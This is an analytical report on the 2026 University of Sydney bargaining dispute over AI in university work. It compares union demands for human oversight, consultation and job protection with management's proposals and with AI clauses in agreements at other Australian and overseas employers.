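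The university would extend the two-lane approach to assessment across whole degrees. Students would have to pass checkpoints before moving to harder material, and some early subjects might become pass/fail. A final assessment would test whether students met the minimum standard for graduation.

Under the fourth domain, *educator capability*, the university expects teachers to understand how AI works and where it fails, use it appropriately in their discipline, judge its output critically, and understand its wider effects on society. Academics would shift from delivering content towards designing courses and coaching students. Training would become part of normal work instead of optional, and an appendix rewrites the university's existing teaching standards to incorporate AI, so lecturers who prefer to avoid the technology would find that increasingly difficult.

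The last domain, *student experience*, covers much of the work of professional staff. The university suggests using AI to answer enquiries, summarise a student's dealings with different services and identify people who may need help. It says wellbeing support "cannot and should not be fully automated" and that students must be able to reach a person easily. For academic support, it wants AI to "complement, rather than replace, educator and professional expertise".

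Human careers advice gets weaker protection. The university envisages delivering personalised services at scale through new AI platforms, with traditional job coaching and career counselling from human advisers added "where effective and needed".

### Workload, jobs and consultation in the Green Paper

In the paper, the university acknowledges that AI will have "significant impacts for promotion, workload and identity" in academic life, and that staff cannot redesign courses and assessments through individual effort alone. The paper calls for dedicated time and resources, recognition in promotion, and workload models that allow for the extra work. It warns that without such support, the changes could be "uneven or unsustainable", but it does not specify hours or a budget for these measures.

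More small classes, supervised assessment and oral exams would require staff, but the university also says that "traditional contact hours may decline" as AI agents take on some of the teaching. Whether it would then need more tutors or fewer depends on how much of the savings it reinvested. The paper does not address staffing levels, which is its most important omission for casual staff.

In its draft strategy, the university warns that AI may displace entry-level jobs and disrupt its graduates' early careers, and proposes to prepare students for this. It does not address redundancies or retraining for its own employees who lose work to AI, nor does it mention the unions or the enterprise agreement. Its promise that AI should not replace people was therefore a statement of principle, and the union would soon accuse management of ignoring it.

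The university proposes a clearer role for students than for staff in overseeing AI. It wants students to have "ongoing input into design, governance and evaluation" of the AI it deploys for learning and student life. It praises existing staff-student panels but proposes no equivalent ongoing role for employees. Staff could comment on the Green Paper through the consultation, which, according to the launch article, would cover faculties, schools, student bodies and governance groups.

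That consultation was separate from the university's duties under the 2023 agreement. The union could argue that the Green Paper already proposed changes to programs and technology, and so required formal consultation with affected staff. Management could reply that it was only inviting discussion and that the duty would begin when it made a specific proposal. Management's reading seems more natural for most of the paper, but it would leave staff without a formal process until after the university had settled its general direction.

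On 14 July 2026 the University of Sydney (2026) announced a three-year research project on the effects of AI on jobs outside the university, with the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, Commonwealth Bank, the consultancy Deloitte and the telecommunications company Telstra. Sandra Peter and Kai Riemer, who direct the university's executive education program, Sydney Executive Plus, lead a team that includes researchers in law and in work and organisation studies.

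The team will examine leadership, training, job design, and AI's effects on productivity and people's experience of work. Scott said the aim was to find solutions that were "practical, productive and people-first", and a Telstra executive promised to share the findings so that workers would benefit too. The announcement named four employers as partners but no union. The project begins with a year of pilot field studies in Australia, so its main findings were unlikely to come in time to inform the bargaining at Sydney.

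## What the union asked for and what management offered, April to August 2026

The NTEU's Sydney branch launched its bargaining campaign on 5 March 2026, three months before the old agreement expired. At a meeting of 300 members, 61 per cent voted to seek a pay rise of 25 per cent over three years, Red Flag reported. They wanted 10 per cent in each of the first two years, then 5 per cent or inflation, whichever was higher. But the union asked management for 20 per cent, the national council's limit.

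The AI claim also appears to have come from the national union. The Sydney log's sentence on "any adverse effects" of AI, which MacroBusiness reproduced from the Sydney Morning Herald, has the same wording as one in the union's log of claims for Griffith University in Queensland (NTEU, 2026). *AI Job Cuts* (2026), a sceptical article from the higher education news service Future Campus, reported that AI was in the union's national template for this bargaining round. The claim was therefore probably not a reaction to Cogniti or anything else particular to Sydney.

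The claim is also too broad to enforce as written, since no employer could promise that a technology will have no adverse effects. A log of claims only opens the talks, and the details come later. The union does not appear to have published a draft AI clause, so this section pieces together its specific demands from officials' statements and press reports. Most of these sources date from the days around the first strike or later, when the union had reason to make its demands sound modest and urgent.

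Bargaining proper began on 14 April, according to CPSU NSW's *University of Sydney* (2026), a bulletin for its members. The first meetings dealt with leave. The parties did not discuss AI until their meetings on 2 and 3 June, just after the agreement's nominal expiry. CPSU NSW told members in its *Enterprise Bargaining update for University of Sydney* (2026) that the university would reply no earlier than the week of 29 June.

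Management had a point about AI when it called the September strike "premature", because its reply had been due for nine weeks at most. The NTEU could answer that nine weeks was long enough to find out whether management would accept any enforceable limit.

### The demands on AI

The union's demand for a human in the loop is the closest to a prohibition. HRD, citing the Australian Financial Review, described it as a ban on automated systems without human oversight. John Buchanan described it more narrowly in the October statement from NTEU NSW, saying that humans should stay in the loop when AI is involved in decision making. Only HRD's version would clearly cover a chatbot that explains a lecture, which is an automated system but arguably makes no decisions.

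Neither version specifies how much the person has to do. A manager who approves 200 automated recommendations in an afternoon without reading them would formally meet the requirement. To have much effect, the clause would have to give that person the time and information to disagree with a recommendation, and the authority to overrule it.

The union also wanted measures to stop AI replicating staff members' voices and images, according to FBC News' *Hundreds of university staff to strike over AI changes* (2026). A faculty with enough recorded lectures could have an AI version of a lecturer teach a course after the lecturer had left. Vince Caughley, secretary of the NTEU's New South Wales division, complained about the recent arrival of "AI avatars in teaching", though HRD did not report where they were in use.

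The reports do not say whether the union wanted a complete ban or a rule requiring consent. A consent rule would protect a permanent professor better than a casual tutor, who may feel unable to refuse because they hope for work next semester.

FBC News also listed protection against AI systems "inappropriately" using Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultural and intellectual property. This property includes stories, designs and language that belong to a community. Copyright suits these poorly because it mostly protects identifiable authors for a limited time.

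The word "inappropriately" suggests a ban with exceptions, and the clause would have to specify who decides what is appropriate. In the Griffith log, the union left its claims on cultural property to be worked out with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander members. Bargaining law may also not cover the whole demand. Protecting material that Indigenous staff bring to their work plainly concerns employment, but a general duty to protect a community's heritage is harder to connect to employment.

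The union's language on job losses was stronger than its reported proposal. Caughley said members wanted "enforceable protections against AI being used to cut jobs", which sounds like a ban, but according to HRD, the union asked for the agreement's provisions to govern "significant AI-driven workplace change". If that means the change management clause, the university would have to publish its plans and consult before cutting jobs, which would delay the cuts but not forbid them.

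The existing clause already covers "technology", so the main gain would be certainty that an AI rollout counts as workplace change. Management could still argue that the change was not "significant".

A separate demand for consultation on smaller changes would deal with that problem. HRD's account calls these changes "trivial", while Buchanan spoke of consulting staff wherever AI is "planned to change work processes". Management would only have to discuss the changes, but staff could discuss each step of gradual automation instead of waiting for one large enough to require consultation. Software companies keep adding AI features to ordinary products, and consulting on every one would exhaust both sides, so the clause would need to exclude routine updates.

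Buchanan also said the union had proposed letting staff and management review the adoption of an AI system if staff identified "significant matters of concern". This proposal also requires only discussion. The review would cause delay if the university had to suspend the system in the meantime, but Buchanan did not mention a suspension.

The 2023 agreement approved by the Fair Work Commission already provides a forum for such talks, the Joint Consultative Committee. It has five union nominees and five managers, meets at least quarterly, and considers significant workplace matters that either side raises. The union could put an AI system on the committee's agenda now. A new right of review would add more if ordinary staff could start a review, and if the university had to act on the findings or explain why it would not.

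The last reported demand is for training when the university introduces new AI systems. Training would cost money, but it would not forbid any system or necessarily delay its introduction, and management already says it wants staff to develop AI skills.

None of these demands would clearly give a lecturer the right to refuse to use AI. Caughley also wanted protection against AI that intensifies workloads or undermines professional judgement, but the reported proposals address those problems only through consultation, review and oversight.

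The World Socialist Web Site dismissed the union's AI demands as "window-dressing" that would give union officials a role in introducing AI instead of opposing its use to eliminate jobs. That criticism is fair to the demands for consultation and review, but too harsh on the demand for human oversight, which would rule out some systems. It also leaves out the union's demand to end forced redundancies, which would protect permanent staff from AI more directly than any of the AI demands.

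### Redundancy, casual work and free speech

Caughley told the news agency NewsWire that job security was at the "heart" of the dispute, although AI made the headlines. *Union shuts down Sydney University* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reports that the union's strike leaflet also put job security first and AI second. Future Campus called the September strike routine industrial action that had attracted attention because people feared for their own jobs. The union's other claims partly support that reading, since several would affect automation without mentioning it.

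The existing agreement permits forced redundancies as a last resort. Nick Riemer, the branch vice-president, said in *Sydney Uni NTEU members go on strike, hold pickets with student support* (Nellist, 2026) that the union wanted to end them and management refused. A ban would apply whatever the reason for abolishing a job, so nobody would have to prove that software, rather than a restructure or a fall in enrolments, was responsible. The university could still shrink its workforce through voluntary redundancies or by leaving positions vacant. But it would have to keep paying staff whose work had gone until they moved to another job or chose to leave, which is probably the main objection to the union's claim.

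Equal redundancy pay for professional and academic staff would make automating administration more expensive. The university's Green Paper suggests using AI to answer student enquiries, which is largely the work of professional staff. Under the 2023 severance scales, professional staff receive fewer weeks of salary than academics when they are made redundant.

The union asked for 17 per cent superannuation for casual staff, which Nellist describes as equal contributions. Peter Chen said in McNamara's report that the union also wanted ongoing work for "as many fixed-term and casual workers as possible". Higher superannuation would remove one of the savings from hiring casuals, but it might also strengthen the financial case for using software to do their work.

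FBC News listed disability rights among the union's concerns without giving details. The 2023 agreement already requires that the joint committee receive annual reports on the university's Disability Inclusion Action Plan, so the union was presumably asking for more than that.

Riemer said management was refusing to lift restrictions it had introduced on expression on campus. Andrew Chuter, an NTEU member in mathematics and a Socialist Alliance election candidate, said the restrictions particularly limited discussion of Gaza. The union's log of claims also sought stronger protection for academic freedom, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *No mention of Labor’s agenda at Australian university staff strikes* (2026).

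### What CPSU NSW wanted

The second union in the negotiations made a narrower written claim on AI. In its April log, CPSU NSW (2026) asked for "limits and guardrails on AI use" in line with the university's sustainability goals, and for protection of staff members' personal data when the university uses AI.

The connection with sustainability comes from the existing agreement, in which the university and the unions agree that long-term job security depends on restricting carbon emissions and reducing energy and water use. AI data centres use a lot of both. But a limit on energy use would not help an administrator whose work an efficient chatbot could do.

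In the June talks the union went further, stressing that any AI tool should "augment the work that staff do, and not replace them". The university used very similar language in its Green Paper two months later, so the two sides agreed on the principle, at least in their stated positions. More generally, CPSU NSW wanted the new agreement to set out rights rather than principles, by giving staff "explicit entitlement" and avoiding "aspirational language".

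Its other claims on jobs overlapped with the NTEU's. It sought better workplace change provisions, equity in redundancy packages, improvements to the review of redundancies, and no unreasonable increase in workload for remaining staff. In May CPSU NSW also raised the problem of professional roles staying vacant for long periods. Vacancies matter in a dispute about automation because an employer can cut jobs without declaring redundancies by not replacing people who leave.

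The university made some concessions. By June it had agreed in principle to give unused money from a staff development fund to applicants it had turned down, but the union was still waiting for an answer on its claim for another $300,000. The NTEU, too, called the talks "not completely unproductive" around the time of the September strike. CPSU NSW did not join that strike and told its members to work as usual.

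### Management's proposals

The university wanted changes of its own. The public descriptions of them come mainly from the NTEU, which opposed them.

One proposal would create new categories of academic employment, which Chen described as "teaching-only roles with no research". This would go further than the 2023 agreement, whose education-focused jobs include a minimum of 20 per cent for scholarship or research. The NTEU called the new jobs career dead ends. The News International reported that Laura Shepherd, a professor on the union's bargaining team, argued that students, some of whom pay up to $50,000, should have access to researchers. For a casual tutor with no security, though, a continuing teaching job might be an improvement, as it was in 2023.

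Riemer objected that staff in such jobs would teach long hours without time to "keep up with the discipline". The Green Paper strengthens this argument, because in it the university expects teachers to redesign their courses, learn where AI fails and judge its output in their own field. That would be difficult for someone whose job is almost entirely teaching.

The other proposal would change the rules for restructuring. The NTEU said it would reduce management's obligation "to genuinely consult", and later said it would make sacking people easier. One reasonable argument for a shorter process is that the 2023 clause requires two stages of consultation even for a restructure that most staff support.

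But this proposal also affected the AI claim, because the union wanted significant AI changes to go through the change management clause. If management agreed to that but weakened the clause, staff would gain a right only to weaker consultation.

Management said it shared the union's aim on AI. A spokesperson agreed that ethical use of AI "requires a human-centred approach" and said this was a key value in the university's Responsible AI Framework. The university also accepted responsibility for giving staff the "opportunities and capabilities" they need as AI changes the workforce. Neither statement addressed whether staff should be able to enforce these commitments, which was the main point in dispute.

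Accounts of management's negotiating position differ slightly. The union said that university leaders had rejected all its AI proposals, according to Daily Baltic's *Sydney University staff stage Australia’s first academic strike over AI* (2026), a second-hand report based on Estonian radio. Eight days after the strike, Future Campus expected management to propose putting AI protections in its policies. In October the union complained that management would not include "meaningful" protections in the agreement.

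These accounts are compatible if management rejected a new AI clause and preferred to rely on its own framework. If it rejected every proposal, it rejected even the training it said staff needed. That would suggest it objected more to making the commitments enforceable than to their content.

### Would a policy be enough?

The union replied that management can withdraw a policy. Legally that is nearly right, because the university has to consult over some policy changes but does not need anyone's consent. It is less certain that management would do so, since the university does not appear to have withdrawn any major AI safeguard since 2023 and has added several.

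A more likely problem is that management keeps the framework but staff cannot use it. A faculty could describe a chatbot as human-centred because it gives lecturers more time for small classes, or because it gives students faster answers, even if it also halves the number of tutors. Putting the phrase "human-centred approach" into the agreement would not help much, because the Fair Work Commission would have little that is specific enough to enforce. The clause would need to specify what the university must do, when, and who can object.

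Management's best argument is that AI changes too quickly for an agreement that lasts about three years, though it didn't make this argument in its reported statements. Rules written in 2026 could be out of date within a year, and changing them would take a staff vote and the Commission's approval. The university could tighten or loosen a policy much faster.

The speed of change also helps the union's case. An observer of the bargaining told Future Campus that "tech works faster than the Fair Work Commission" and that any technology this round left out would be in place before the next one began in three years. If staff waited for the technology to settle, they would be bargaining over systems the university already depended on.

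The argument about speed is also weak against most of the union's demands, because a duty to consult or provide training does not become obsolete when a new model comes out. It is stronger against a ban on automated systems without human oversight, since a rule that makes sense for today's systems might be wasteful for better ones.

One possible compromise is to put minimum rights in the agreement and the details in a policy. The 2023 agreement takes a similar approach to academic workloads, with clauses on both the principles for allocating work and the workload allocation policy.

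Caughley also accused management of acting against its own Green Paper, which described AI as one of the most consequential transformations in the history of higher education. Caughley said the university was nonetheless rushing ahead without evidence, consultation or due diligence.

This complaint is weaker than it sounds, because an organisation can think a change is momentous and conclude that it should move quickly, and the Green Paper invited comment. The complaint about evidence is fairer, because in July the University of Sydney had announced its three-year project on how AI will change work, so it evidently considered important questions unanswered.

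The union could have quoted other passages in the same document that supported its case better. The university wrote that AI should not replace people and called for human accountability when AI informs decisions. Publishing those principles in August was awkward while the university was refusing to bargain over a requirement for human involvement. It also warned that its reforms would be unsustainable unless staff had dedicated time for them, yet it was proposing jobs that, on the union's account, would leave no time for research. Management could sincerely hold these principles and still think they didn't belong in an enterprise agreement. But staff would then have to rely on management's goodwill, which was why the union had objected to policies.

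### If a chatbot replaced tutors

In October, Buchanan asked what postgraduate would want to attend a university where students who ask a tutor a question "get referred to a chat bot instead".

Suppose a first-year subject has 12 casual tutors. The faculty pays each tutor for an hour a week to answer students' questions, which comes to 156 hours over a 13-week semester. It then builds a Cogniti agent to answer the questions and stops paying for those hours. A permanent lecturer writes the agent's instructions and deals with any questions it cannot answer.

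If only policy applied, the faculty could switch the agent on immediately. The tutors could object that the framework puts people first, and the dean could reply that the lecturer is accountable for the agent and that students can now get help at midnight. The tutors could complain to their supervisors and the union could campaign against the change, but no outside body would decide whether the faculty had followed its principles.

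The first argument under the 2023 change clause would be over whether it applied. The effects on staff would have to be significant, which can include a reduction in job opportunities. If tutors each worked four paid hours a week and lost one, they would lose a quarter of their work and have a good case. Casual staff appear able to use the clause because it does not exclude them, as the redundancy and redeployment terms do.

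If the faculty made the change between semesters, when the tutors had no current contracts, it might claim that only the lecturer was directly affected. It could then use the much simpler consultation that the agreement requires for a change affecting one person.

If the full process applied, the faculty would have to complete both stages of consultation, and the union could ask the joint committee to examine the proposal. If the faculty skipped a stage, the union could start a formal dispute, and the existing arrangements would have to stay in place until the dispute procedure ended. That might save the tutors' hours for a semester, but the faculty could still cut the hours after consulting properly, without owing the tutors severance pay.

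Under the union's claim, the faculty would have to consult even on a smaller change, so it would matter less whether the change was significant. The lecturer would receive training. If the agent gave students wrong answers, staff could ask for a joint review. If the faculty wanted the agent to speak in the lecturer's voice, the lecturer would have some protection.

The demand for human oversight is the most likely to preserve paid work, but its effect would depend on how it was worded. If a person had to approve every answer before a student saw it, the faculty would save little and might abandon the plan. If the lecturer only had to read a sample each Friday, the faculty could comply and still cut all 156 hours. A rule limited to decisions might not cover the agent unless the agent did something like granting extensions.

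A ban on forced redundancies would not help these tutors, because the faculty could offer them less work the next semester without dismissing them. They would be much safer in continuing jobs, so the union's claim for secure employment, which does not mention AI, may be the most useful to them.

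## AI clauses at other universities, 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Future Campus counted 16 universities where AI was a subject of bargaining, although neither side was pushing hard on it at most of them. The universities that had already settled conceded much less than the Sydney branch wanted. Western Sydney University promised its staff training and a chance to comment before it adopts an AI system. Adelaide University put AI under its rules for restructuring, and the University of Newcastle made two agreements with no AI clause.

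Public accounts of these deals contain nothing like the human-in-the-loop requirement that NTEU NSW demanded at Sydney. An Australian news publisher had accepted something close to it in 2025, so the demand was ambitious for a university but not unheard of.

### Western Sydney's AI clause

In December 2025, after 23 bargaining meetings at Western Sydney University, CPSU NSW listed the AI clause as "still to be negotiated" and predicted a robust discussion (*Western Sydney University*, 2025). The unions and management reached a general in-principle agreement by the end of January. NTEU members waited another five months for the text, a delay that World Socialist Web Site (2026) criticised while the talks continued. The separate agreements for academic and professional staff both took effect on 10 September 2026 and nominally expire on 1 January 2030, according to the university's *Enterprise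 Agreements*.

According to Future Campus, the university must provide "appropriate training and support to employees affected by the implementation" of an AI system, and must take into account employees' views about the likely impact of a proposed system before deciding to implement it.

Staff can enforce both duties because they are in the agreements. The duty to consider views is easier to enforce because it clearly requires a university to consider them before it decides. The training duty is vaguer, and staff who got a one-hour webinar would have trouble proving that it wasn't "appropriate".

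The timing is better for staff than the legal minimum, which lets an employer make a definite decision before it consults. The quoted wording also doesn't limit consultation to significant changes. Unless another part of the agreements does, staff can comment on small AI changes as well as large ones, which the Sydney union was also seeking.

But management only has to consider what staff tell it. If everyone on an enquiries team objected that a system for drafting replies would lead to job losses, the university could consider the objection, buy the system and shrink the team under the ordinary restructuring rules.

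The clause also came too late for what was probably Western Sydney University's widest AI rollout. On 16 July, eight weeks before the new agreements took effect, the university gave all staff, including casuals, access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so staff could not use their new right to comment on the decision. They may be able to use it when the university adopts other systems, but it is less clear whether a major upgrade to Copilot would count as a new system.

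### The campaign for a No vote

The agreements' main opponent was the Western Sydney University Rank-and-File Committee, a group of staff. In *Staff and students oppose sellout union deals at Western Sydney University* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, the committee warned that the university could use AI systems "to eliminate jobs". Neither of the two duties that Future Campus quotes restricts redundancies, which supports the committee's warning.

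The committee's complaint about workload is harder to judge because the committee quoted only part of the clause. It objected that management could give professional staff more work because of "new workflows and processes, or changes to technical systems and infrastructure", which would certainly include AI. The rest of the clause might authorise the extra work or might require supervisors to manage it.

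World Socialist Web Site's most detailed criticism concerned restructuring. If a new structure has fewer positions than people, the university first asks for volunteers for redundancy. If too many people remain for substantially similar jobs, it ranks them through a "Comparative Assessment Process", which the site argued lets management pick and choose. The same process would apply to staff whose team had lost half its positions to software.

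Over their four years, the agreements ordinarily let the university put an employee through only one restructure that could end in dismissal. The committee objected that the limit does not apply in "exceptional circumstances", such as a large cut in government funding, which is a broad exception. Even so, the limit may protect staff from AI better than the AI clause does, because someone who had kept their job through one restructure would not normally face dismissal in another if a better model came out a year later.

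The NTEU defended the deal mainly on other grounds. The branch president, David Burchell, told members in an email quoted by the World Socialist Web Site that it offered important improvements in "conversion, organisational change, casual rights, academic workloads and pay". Damien Cahill, the union's general secretary, had already cited Western Sydney as one of several universities where bargaining had won better job security and "new workplace protections". CPSU NSW's *Professional Staff* (2026) urged a Yes vote and praised the stronger change management clauses, but did not list AI among the wins.

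The union could also point to its record in "Reset", the university's 2025 restructure. Management had announced plans to cut up to 400 jobs. According to NTEU (2025), it then agreed to make no forced redundancies and to find a suitable job for any ongoing employee whose role it abolished. The committee held the unions partly responsible for the restructure, which cut nearly 200 jobs and displaced about 600 professional staff. Both accounts can be true, because an employer can abolish a job without dismissing the person in it.

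### What the ballots showed

NTEU members at Western Sydney endorsed the agreements on 2 July by 45 votes to 18, with 7 abstentions. They had received the two documents, each about 120 pages, three days earlier. The World Socialist Web Site reported that some members learned of the meeting at the last minute and that others were busy marking. Burchell told the meeting that the branch was "leading the charge" nationally.

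The all-staff ballot ran from 27 to 29 July. Staff outside the unions had first seen the documents only a week earlier, during the busy first week of semester. The academic agreement won 83 per cent of the votes cast and the professional agreement 92 per cent. But according to World Socialist Web Site, turnout was only about 12 per cent among academics and 17 per cent among professional staff, so roughly one academic in ten voted Yes.

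Indifference seems to explain the turnout better than discontent, which was the website's explanation. By the website's own figures, only about one academic in 50 voted No, despite a campaign that gave unhappy staff a reason to do so. The timing probably also kept some people from voting. Cahill's claim that staff had "overwhelmingly" approved the deal is accurate for those who voted but misleading about the whole workforce.

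Turnout at Newcastle that month was higher, at 31 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of professional staff. None of the four ballots reached the 50 per cent turnout that the law requires for strike ballots, although only union members can vote in those. Because so few people voted, and the documents were so long, the results are almost no evidence of what staff thought of the AI terms.

### Agreements without an AI clause

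NTEU members at the University of Newcastle struck three times during 15 months of negotiations, the World Socialist Web Site reported. The resulting agreements took effect on 2 September 2026, the day of Sydney's first strike, and nominally expire on 1 September 2029. Future Campus found no mention of AI in them.

The academic agreement published by the University of Newcastle (2026) gives staff some protection by providing for consultation on "major workplace change", including changes in technology that are likely to have significant effects on them. The listed effects include redundancies, outsourcing, fewer job or promotion opportunities and major changes in the skills required.

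The list also includes "the need to retrain staff members", which could cover many AI systems that eliminate no jobs but require staff to retrain. An AI assistant that staff could learn to use in an afternoon might not qualify.

A joint committee with four NTEU representatives and four from the university generally meets every two months. Its role includes consultation on policies that affect working conditions, so the union could expect to discuss an AI policy there. But the committee has no veto, and policies are not part of the agreement unless the agreement specifically includes them.

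Another clause could matter if Newcastle wanted to build an AI tutor from a lecturer's course materials. The university claims ownership of intellectual property that staff create in their jobs, with exceptions and subject to the law on moral rights. It must give the creator at least half of any net return from exploiting that property. The lecturer might therefore receive some of the income if the university sold the tutor to other institutions, but would receive nothing if it used the tutor only to save on its own teaching costs.

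The University of Newcastle (2026) has a separate agreement for professional staff, with clauses on job redesign, workload and workplace change. In a summary of the bargaining, the university said it had agreed to improve consultation, make redundancy a last resort and clarify how it manages workloads when positions are vacant. Unfilled professional jobs were also a complaint at Sydney.

The academic agreement also contains a binding duty that could deliver very little. Newcastle must "evaluate options" for creating continuing jobs to replace casual and other insecure academic work. The union could complain of a breach if the university never evaluated any options, but the university would probably comply even if it evaluated them and rejected them all.

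The Newcastle model would add almost nothing at Sydney, whose 2023 change management clause already covers technology in very similar words. Adelaide's first agreement goes slightly further. According to Future Campus, it deals with AI under "major organisational workplace change". Naming AI should at least settle whether it can count as workplace change. The Fair Work Commission had not yet approved the agreement when Future Campus reported on it, so its terms were not yet enforceable.

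### Australian Catholic University

Early in 2026, the provost of Australian Catholic University, Julie Cogin, told staff that the parties had agreed in principle on the use of AI. They were still negotiating over older disputes about academic workloads, flexible work and change management, and were meeting up to three times a week. The NTEU had nevertheless given notice of a 24-hour strike on 11 March.

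Cogin did not describe the AI terms, so the announcement is weak evidence of what a university will accept, though it shows that one university's management was willing to reach some agreement on AI in bargaining. The terms may also have left jobs unresolved, because the parties had not finished negotiating the change management clause.

### Stronger and weaker models elsewhere

The best Australian precedent for Sydney's demands comes from journalism. In December 2025 the Fair Work Commission approved an agreement between the news publisher Private Media and its journalists' union. The agreement requires human oversight of AI in editorial work and limits the company's freedom to replace employees with AI, according to the law firm CGLaw's briefing *Landmark Agreement Restricts AI Use* (2026). The company must also consult staff before it introduces rules governing AI.

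Universities could fairly object that requiring a human check would be harder for them. An editor normally reads an article before publication anyway, so the requirement changes little, but a teaching chatbot may answer thousands of questions a week, too many for staff to check one by one. The objection is much weaker for decisions about hiring, dismissal or a student's final grade, because these are fewer and more serious.

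Cbus, a superannuation fund, accepted a milder clause. Its agreement defines AI, requires consultation on changes that result from AI, and adds five days of consultation if AI affects someone's role. In *A gold standard*, the Finance Sector Union called these protections the first of their kind at an Australian finance employer. The definition should reduce arguments over whether the clause covers ordinary software.

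In March 2026, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2026) identified negotiated AI terms at only five American universities and colleges that offer four-year degrees, including Brown and Michigan.

A written AI provision can give staff little protection. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI language. The memo places no restriction on the technology. It lets Harvard use AI "in its sole discretion" and allows the union to raise concerns at a joint committee.

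Joint committees can be more useful than this. At the University of Technology Sydney, CPSU NSW (2026) planned to use a committee created by the new enterprise agreement to monitor a restructure that cut 146.8 full-time equivalent positions. The AAUP thinks such committees work best when the parties bring in outside experts, but warns that unions can end up waiving their right to bargain over new technology. The Sydney branch's proposal for joint reviews of AI systems carries a similar risk if staff can discuss the systems but have no power over decisions.

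The known terms in Australia compare as follows:

| Subject | Western Sydney | Newcastle | Private Media and Cbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None reported | None | Cbus defines AI |
| Consultation | Management must consider staff views before deciding to implement an AI system | Required for major workplace change, including changes in technology | Cbus must consult on AI-related changes, with five extra days if a role is affected |
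| Job loss | No AI-specific limit reported; general limit on repeated restructures | No AI-specific limit; redundancy is a last resort | Private Media has limits on replacing employees with AI |
| Human decision-making | None reported | No AI-specific rule | Private Media must keep human oversight of AI in editorial work |
| Surveillance | None reported | No AI-specific rule | None reported |
| Workload | Training and support for affected staff; no AI-specific limit reported | General workload rules only | None reported |
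| Dispute rights | General dispute procedure covers the AI duties | General dispute procedure covers consultation on major change | General dispute procedures cover the AI terms |

Western Sydney's clause is the obvious compromise for Sydney. It would meet the union's demand for training and part of its demand for consultation. Because another university in the same city has already accepted the clause, Sydney's management would find it hard to argue that it was unworkable. The union would still have to win its demands on human oversight and on the copying of staff members' voices and images, for which there is no known precedent at an Australian university.

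### The dispute at the University of Melbourne

In October 2026, after almost a year of negotiations, NTEU members at the University of Melbourne took longer action than their Sydney colleagues. Missen (2026) reported in *Industrial disputes & news* that they struck all day on Monday 12 October, then refused to teach from Tuesday to Friday. The teaching ban was set to cancel lectures, tutorials, seminars and laboratory classes.

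The Sydney branch's AI demands mostly concern how management uses the technology, while staff at Melbourne were more worried about how students use it. They said that protecting academic integrity from AI was making already heavy workloads "balloon". This can happen even at a university that never automates a job, because teachers still have to redesign assignments and investigate suspected misconduct.

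The union's most relevant claim at Melbourne was for a limit on weekly working hours, which would make paid overtime possible. Under such a limit, if a lecturer with a full workload spent another six hours a week on new assessments, the university might have to pay for those hours or take other work away, rather than leave the lecturer to work them unpaid.

Under an hours limit, nobody has to prove that AI caused the extra work. But the limit would be difficult to apply to academics, who often work at home and do not always separate teaching from research. It would also do little for anyone whose job the university automated.

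The branch's other claims closely resembled Sydney's. They included job security, sick leave for casual staff and 17 per cent superannuation for casuals.

### The claims at the University of Auckland

The NTEU's work also influenced bargaining in New Zealand. In the Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026), Leon Salter, a lecturer on the union's Auckland branch committee, said the Australians had been ahead in developing their claims, which had helped the branch.

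The dispute at Auckland began in 2025, when the vice-chancellor at the time told a staff meeting that the university would embrace AI. The union branch surveyed its members, and many objected that management was proceeding without consultation or planning. They also thought management's use of AI fell short of the university's sustainability goals and its obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown.

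The branch then drafted claims for agreed principles on AI and for staff to help design the systems the university introduces, so that these systems would not harm jobs, privacy, students' learning, teaching or research. It also asked for transparency about how the university uses AI, how the tools work and whether each tool suits its task.

Co-design could give staff more influence than Western Sydney's clause, which lets them comment on a system management has already proposed. Staff who help design an enquiries chatbot, for example, could insist that it pass difficult cases to a person. Their influence would depend on whether management could overrule them. Agreed principles would be weaker unless the parties turned them into specific duties, as with the Responsible AI Framework at Sydney.

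Salter's complaint about workload was almost the same as Melbourne's. Staff were redesigning assessments to test what students really knew, without extra time or money. Ti Lamusse, the union's co-president, called AI the "number one stress" among the academics Lamusse talks to, particularly in the humanities and social sciences. That is one official's impression, but unions in two countries have now complained about the workload.

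Lamusse said professional staff had more mixed views. Some thought AI helped them work better, while others feared losing their jobs. The national union was drafting its own AI policy in September, and Lamusse wanted it to rule out job losses and require that people make hiring decisions.

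## The first strike and the OpenAI agreement, September 2026

NTEU members at the University of Sydney struck for 24 hours on Wednesday 2 September 2026. Management had at least nine days' warning. The university's notice to students dated 24 August, *What you need to know about planned industrial action* (2026), described the stoppage as protected industrial action, so management accepted that it was lawful.

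Members must therefore have approved the strike in a valid ballot. News reports of the strike did not give the result, so the margin is unclear. Because a ballot's authority normally lapses after 30 days, the result probably came between early August and the date of the notice.

### Pickets and online classes

The university moved almost all classes online and warned that it might cancel laboratory sessions that it could neither move nor reschedule. Striking lecturers and tutors could decide whether to make up a cancelled class. The campus stayed open, but according to HRD, students and staff needed identification to enter buildings. The main student centre opened for four hours, and most libraries closed.

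Picketing began at 7 am. Management's instructions about the picket lines helped the union, probably more than management intended. Management warned that blocking anyone's way onto campus was unlawful, but also asked people not to force their way through a line. It said security officers would attend but would not physically help anyone to cross.

The newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia reported that "walls of unionists" in purple T-shirts had closed the entrances on Parramatta Road, and that the union had shut the university down. Nick Riemer, the branch vice-president, made a more modest claim to Nellist, saying that very few people were coming through and that quite a few turned back after hearing why staff were on strike. The university had already advised people to work and study from home, so the campus would have been quiet anyway, and neither account is good evidence of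 the pickets' effect.

Picketers played music and sang, and speakers gave hourly talks on Australian protest history at the footbridge over Parramatta Road. The strikers and their supporters then marched to Eastern Avenue, in the centre of the campus, for a rally.

Moving classes online allowed staff who were not striking to teach without crossing a picket line, and students to attend without seeing one. It did not replace anyone on strike, since a striking tutor's class did not run in either format. In *USyd Staff Strike* (2026), the Students' Representative Council told students that attending an online class would break the strike, and that they should join the pickets rather than stay at home.

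Daily Baltic suggested, more speculatively, that AI could do strikers' work and make their absence harder to notice. This is plausible for small tasks, since a Cogniti agent can answer a student's question whether or not the lecturer is working. There is no report that the university used AI to cover for strikers, and its published plans relied on staff who were still working and on cancelled classes.

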